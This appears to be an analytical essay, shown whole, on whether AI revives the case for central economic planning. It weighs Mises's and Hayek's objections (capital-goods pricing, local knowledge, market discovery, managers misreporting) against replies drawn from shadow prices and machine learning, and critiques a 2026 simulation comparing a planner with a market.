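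Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski drew a political conclusion from such companies in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). They argue that inside Walmart or Amazon, managers and software move goods according to a plan, on the scale of a national economy, and departments do not buy from one another in a market. As a cautionary example they cite Sears, an American department-store chain that declined steeply and whose chairman had made its divisions compete with one another. If planning works on this scale for private profit, they see no technical reason why a democratic public could not use it for other ends.

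Critics usually reply that these firms plan with prices they did not set. When Walmart decides whether to store goods in a warehouse or truck them straight to its shops, it compares rents, wages and the cost of diesel, all of which come from markets outside the company. Streetwise Professor makes the same point about an AI planner. The planner could learn a lot from the prices in millions of transactions, but once it allocated the resources itself, those transactions would stop and it would lose its source of information.

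Walmart's success is good evidence that one organisation can track and move a huge range of goods without an internal market. A defender of planning could argue that Lange's board or Kantorovich's method would supply prices if there were no outside market either. That may be so, but Walmart's success is not evidence for it, because Walmart has always had outside prices.

### Who is arguing for planning

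Phillips and Rozworski, Cockshott and Cottrell, and some Chinese writers want a planned economy. Boing Boing's *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* (2017) describes a proposal by economists at Sichuan University in which the state would own all substantial assets. Machine learning would inform the central plan, which would work alongside managed online markets modelled on eBay and Alibaba. Quillette's *AI and the End of Capitalism* (2022) reports that Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, hoped state-owned AI would make planning work, but says Feng is probably wrong.

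In August 2026, the columnist Martin Sandbu suggested in the *Financial Times* that AI might lead to a socialist planned economy instead of a more intense capitalism. INDEP, a network that campaigns for democratic planning, reprints the key passage in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) and summarises Sandbu as arguing that AI makes a socialist economy possible. Sandbu's own wording is more conditional, saying that AI could serve such an economy if it fulfils even part of its promise. The column's boldest claim, which Streetwise Professor quotes to attack it, is that AI might predict better than prices can what people want, what producers can make, and at what cost. A person could accept this claim about feasibility without wanting a planned economy.

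Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, calls "AI socialism" a superficial critique of Hayek in his 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He doubts that AI could do all the market's computing and data collection, and argues that concentrated power would be dangerous even if it could. He gives the example of the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, when Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Acemoglu thinks AI poses a deeper challenge to Hayek because a few companies, such as Google and Microsoft, may centralise information within a market economy. He proposes regulation to keep the economy decentralised. He is still often cited as sympathetic to AI planning, and FEE reports a remark of his that AI could make central planning more plausible.

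Zou accepts in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens the case for certain kinds of planning, such as logistics, but denies that it refutes Hayek. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go further than Zou on the economics, but they do not advocate state planning either.

The position of the Chinese economists who attracted attention in August 2026 is harder to classify. Nikolaev (2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti, reports an account in *The Economist* of Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, who think AI could cure the shortages that plagued Soviet planning. He names none of them and gives no details of a proposal. *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (Stenlund, 2026) describes an *Economist* editorial from the same month that presented AI as a political risk to the Communist Party.

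Other Chinese writers who connect AI with communism make a different argument. In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (Pearls and Irritations), the economist Yanis Varoufakis reports that Marxist economists in China expect robots to make goods so abundant that the goods lose nearly all their exchange value. In *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗* ("AI Has Arrived, Can Communism Be Far Behind?"), Kou (2018) writes about the future of work and who should own the machines. Neither argument covers how a planner would allocate resources that are still scarce.

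In this debate, OGAS serves more as a warning than as a model. Cosmos Institute cites Glushkov's 1962 proposal as an early promise that computers would rescue planning, and argues that even a superintelligent planner would need prices. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a Dutch pension investor's reply to Sandbu, instead uses the example of Chile, whose government tried in the early 1970s to manage the economy from a computerised control room in Santiago until a military coup ended the experiment. Neither Acemoglu's column nor Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter mentions OGAS.

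## The Hayekian objections and the replies to them

Critics of AI planning usually cite Hayek's knowledge problem, but they use the term for four different objections: planners would have no prices for capital goods, they could not collect local knowledge, some of that knowledge would not exist without competition, and the people who report to planners would gain by lying. Better computers and AI help far more with some of these problems than with others.

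### Prices for capital goods

Nikolai Fedorenko, whose economists competed with Glushkov for the leadership's support, once joked that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and balanced plan for the following year. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, repeats the joke in his foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay. He adds that the planners would fail even with 30,000 years of computer time.

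Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist administration could not work out the cheapest way to supply goods, even if people could still trade consumer goods for money and it knew exactly which goods they needed most. His example is a new railway, which would make some freight cheaper but would take labour, iron, coal and machines to build and maintain. An investor in a market economy can compare the costs and savings in money, but a socialist administration has only quantities in different units, such as hours of labour and tonnes of iron, which it cannot add together.

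Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) argue in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* that the prices are missing because there are no private owners. For the same reason, Mises thought it useless to let a state coal syndicate "sell" to a state iron syndicate.

The best reply is Kantorovich's, and Mises came close to it. He conceded that planners might value a material by asking which needs would go unmet without it. A shadow price is the answer to that question. Mises denied that planners could express such values in a common unit, but Kantorovich's method expresses them all in units of the plan's goal.

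A planner could handle the railway in the same way. In the earlier example, 90 tonnes of steel and 90 units of electricity made ploughs and pumps worth 60 points, and steel had a shadow price of a third of a point. Suppose a railway takes 60 tonnes of steel. At the shadow price, that steel is worth 20 points. But the remaining 30 tonnes are enough for only 30 pumps, so the value of output actually falls by 30 points. Shadow prices, like market prices, are reliable only for fairly small changes. A planner with a computer can avoid the error by solving the plan twice, with and without the railway.

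Mises's attack on labour accounting has held up better. He imagined two goods that each take ten hours of labour in total, although one contains twice as much of a scarce raw material. Labour accounting assigns both the same cost. The objection is a problem for Cockshott and Cottrell, whose planners compare selling prices with labour content, but not for Kantorovich, whose method would put a price on the raw material.

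Mises's followers do not accept that shadow prices answer him, even for a planner with a clear goal and accurate data.

### Which objection is decisive?

In a postscript to the same edition of Mises, the economist Joseph Salerno argues that planners could not calculate even if they knew everyone's wants and every available resource and technique. He accuses Hayek's followers of retreating from this claim to a weaker one, that planners would lack information. He says the retreat began in the 1930s, when Hayek and his colleague Lionel Robbins accepted that the planners' equations had a solution in theory.

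Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes Robbins saying that one could imagine solving the planning problem on paper, and Hayek saying that such a solution was not logically contradictory. But Hayek insisted in 1982 that he had never conceded the point to the socialists. Peter Boettke, an economist at George Mason University, defends him in a 2024 essay collection from the IEA, a British free-market think tank. Boettke reads Hayek as meaning that the equations had a solution only if somebody already had all the data, which nobody could.

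If Salerno is right, even an AI that knew everything about an economy could not plan it. His main argument is that the existing factories and skills would not suit the new plan, even if wants and techniques stopped changing. During the transition, planners would have to choose among countless ways of converting those factories and skills, while the stock of machines changed every month.

Although no human mind could survey all those paths, a planner can treat steel this year and steel next year as different goods and solve for the whole path at once. This makes the problem enormously larger, as Shalizi warned, but better computers and approximate methods can reduce that difficulty. Hayek's objection is stronger because it would hold no matter how much computing power the planners had.

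Salerno says the Soviet Union's survival does not refute Mises, because its planners could observe and copy prices and techniques from the world market. By the same reasoning, its shortages do not prove Mises right, since no economy on that scale has ever existed without outside prices to copy.

### Local and tacit knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that economists had fully worked out the mathematical conditions for the best use of resources, but he denied that any one person could have all the local facts needed to apply them. Martinelli gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. A planner might know her bank balance and her commute, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

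*The Use of Knowledge in Society* also makes the more practical objection that a central board works from statistics, which must lump together things that differ in quality or location, even though those differences may determine how someone should use them. This objection applied to Gosplan's broad groups of goods, but it applies much less to modern software, which can track every batch of steel separately. Sensors can also report a broken machine within seconds, so a good deal of short-lived knowledge can now reach a centre in time.

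Machine learning can capture some tacit knowledge, which had seemed the hardest kind to collect because people cannot report what they cannot put into words. An experienced operator may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. A model trained on recordings of pumps and records of their later breakdowns can learn to recognise that sound without a description.

Craig Pirrong, who writes the blog Streetwise Professor, thinks that all this is still a small fraction of what is needed. In his reply to Martin Sandbu's *Financial Times* column, he allows that AI might predict which car he would like from his income, address and past purchases. But he doubts that it could determine how he weighs leisure against consumption, which may change from day to day. In production, workers learn by using a machine, and much of what they learn stays in their heads. Employers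 already struggle to find out what their employees know, and use accounting systems and pay schemes partly for that purpose. Pirrong asks why it would be easy for AI.

His point about employees is good, because they may have reasons to withhold what they know. The example of leisure is weaker. Lange's scheme keeps markets for jobs and consumer goods, so people's choices would still reveal many of their preferences. Pirrong also says that AI is limited to the history in its training data and cannot keep up with events. That is out of date, because AI systems in late 2026 can look up current information and read live measurements as they work.

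Some supporters of planning would rather leave practical knowledge with the people who have it. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* proposes combining algorithms with protocols that let people bring their know-how and aims into production decisions. Such supporters concede much of Hayek's case, since he too wanted to leave the final decisions to those who know the circumstances.

AI has weakened this objection more than any of the others, but nobody has measured how much local knowledge it can transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model shows only what would follow if AI could transfer such knowledge. Even with better AI, records would show what people did in the situations they met, but not what a factory could do with a material nobody has yet offered it.

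### Knowledge that markets create

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computing power cannot replace the discoveries that firms make by competing. As Conversable Economist explains the idea, firms do not know their costs until they produce, and shoppers do not know what they will choose until they face the choice. Boettke goes further in his IEA essay, saying that this knowledge does not exist outside market competition.

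He finds an early version of the argument in Enrico Barone, an Italian economist whom socialists often cite as an ally. Barone showed in 1908 that a socialist ministry could in principle solve the equations for a whole economy if it knew how much of each input every product required. But he added that nobody could work out the cheapest production methods in advance. The ministry would have to find them by experiment, and some experiments would fail.

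In the two-good economy, making each unit of good 1 takes 0.4 units of good 2. Suppose an untried process would need only 0.3. The economy could then supply final users with the same 40 units of each good while making about 76 units of good 1 and 70 of good 2, instead of 80 of each. Until someone builds and runs the process, no plant's records contain the figure 0.3, so an AI that read every record in the country would not find it. The AI might predict the figure from chemistry or engineering, but someone would still have to test the prediction.

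The number of people who experiment also matters. The Mises Institute describes a 2014 model by the economist Pedro Bento in which firms cannot tell how good a technological opportunity is until they try it. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A planner could also pay for ten attempts, but if one office picks them all using the same forecast, the same mistake may affect them all. In a market, an inventor can go ahead with a single backer even if everyone else rejects the idea.

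Martinelli argues that neither a government nor an AI could ever do an entrepreneur's job, because entrepreneurs constantly set themselves new goals. Governments take their goals from voters or rulers, and AI systems take theirs from developers, training data and users. Martinelli calls an agent proactive if it sets itself a new goal, as a person does when she suddenly leaves the office to walk by a lake. A chess program is only reactive, because it finds new ways to reach a goal that somebody else gave it. When an entrepreneur decides to import copper, traffic in the Suez Canal becomes relevant to the business, though no planner would have had a reason to collect that information for it.

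Martinelli's argument relies too heavily on this distinction. By his own account, entrepreneurs have a standing aim, profit, and invent intermediate goals to serve it. AI agents now do the same when a user gives them a broad task. To support his case, he claims that human-level general AI is impossible in principle, but his conclusion covers only technology as currently understood. He also requires a planner to give each person the exact car they would have bought in a free market. A government that wanted a different result, such as a more equal one, would not accept that test.

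Boettke's statement that creativity cannot be reduced to algorithms also looks weak now that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. However, a new product has to be tested on customers and cannot be checked by computer like a proof. An inventive AI would therefore still need experiments in the real economy, and someone would have to decide which ones to pay for and when to stop them.

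Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the view that advances in computing make no difference to whether planning is feasible. They are right at least that computing makes discovery easier, since simulation can rule out many bad designs before anyone builds them. The Hayekian objection remains strong against a single planner who approves every experiment, but it is weaker against an economy with public ownership and many independent experimenters. Martinelli leaves such decentralised schemes for another paper.

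### The incentive to misreport

Mises and Hayek mostly kept incentives out of the debate. According to Boettke, they assumed well-meaning planners to show that even they would fail. But a planner depends on figures from people who have their own interests.

Suppose the makers of good 2 really need 0.3 units of good 1 for each unit they produce, but tell the planner that they need 0.4. The planner solves the equations correctly and gets this plan:

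| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Planned output of good 1 | 80 | 92.9 |
| Planned output of good 2 | 80 | 85.7 |
| Good 1 sent to the makers of good 2 | 24 | 34.3 |
| Good 1 they actually use | 24 | 25.7 |
| Good 1 left in their stores | 0 | 8.6 |
| Each good delivered to final users | 40 | 40 |

Both material balances close, and final users get what the plan promised. The only sign of trouble is a surplus of good 1 in the storerooms of the plants that lied. If the economy can make at most 80 units of each good, the planner has to cut final deliveries of good 1 from 40 to 32, and the other 8 units go into the same storerooms. The calculation is exact in both cases, so a faster computer would give the same answer sooner.

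Managers have good reasons to exaggerate their needs, since spare materials protect them against late deliveries and make the next target easier to meet. A private firm can overstate its needs too, but it has to pay for the steel it does not use. Lange's planners could also charge for steel, but the charge would deter a state manager only if he bore some of the loss himself. Mises doubted that bonuses would make managers careful enough, because the managers of successful companies often own shares in them or hope to.

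Cockshott and Cottrell recognised the problem. In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* reproduces, they write that planners need measures and incentives that make accurate reporting worthwhile. AI could help with the measures by comparing a plant's claims with its meter readings and with reports from similar plants. If nine plants report 0.3 and the tenth reports 0.4, the liar is easy to find. Comparing plants fails if all ten exaggerate or if only one plant makes the good, and managers can use AI themselves to invent consistent records. Better monitoring would reduce lying, but more computing power would not design the rewards that planners need to make honesty worthwhile.

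### A simulated planner against a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero 2026) reports a computer simulation that appears to favour the planner. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner observes consumer demand with an average error of about 3 per cent and calculates output targets from an input-output table, using the same formula as in the two-good example. In the market version, firms adjust their output to expected profits over ten rounds, and prices rise where demand exceeds supply. An enhanced market version has smoother price changes and larger reserves.

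A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. In five test economies kept apart from the first ten, the average loss was 0.110 for the planner, 0.313 for the market and 0.270 for the enhanced market. The planner also had the lowest loss in all 100 further economies that Fernández Salguero generated.

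He then explains why these results do not show that planning is better:

- Only the planner uses the production table. The firms do not buy inputs from one another, so they cannot respond to a shortage further up the supply chain.
- The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets new ones enter. In a representative run, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7 per cent, had no firm at all.
- The program fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, whatever the planner does.
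- The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand, and the scoring rewards exactly this. The markets have no such rule.
- The scoring compares the planner's total output with final demand. In the two-good economy, this would mean counting all 80 units as available to final users, although production uses up half of them.

Running more economies cannot correct these faults, because every run contains them.

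The simulation also does not test Hayek's objection. Each economy includes some hidden local information, and the program gives the planner regional averages of it with a little random error. The planner therefore starts with a version of the knowledge that Hayek said no central board could collect. The simulation also omits discovery, since neither planners nor firms can invent a product or a production method. Instead, the program uses preset conditions to calculate a penalty for failure to innovate.

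A separate test of misreporting has a similar weakness. Simulated claimants overstated their needs by 15 to 140 per cent, and audits caught 91 per cent of the lies. But the program gave the auditors a nearly accurate signal that nobody could corrupt. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer contest, in which planner and firms would face the same production table, see only the information available from their position, and pay for anything more.
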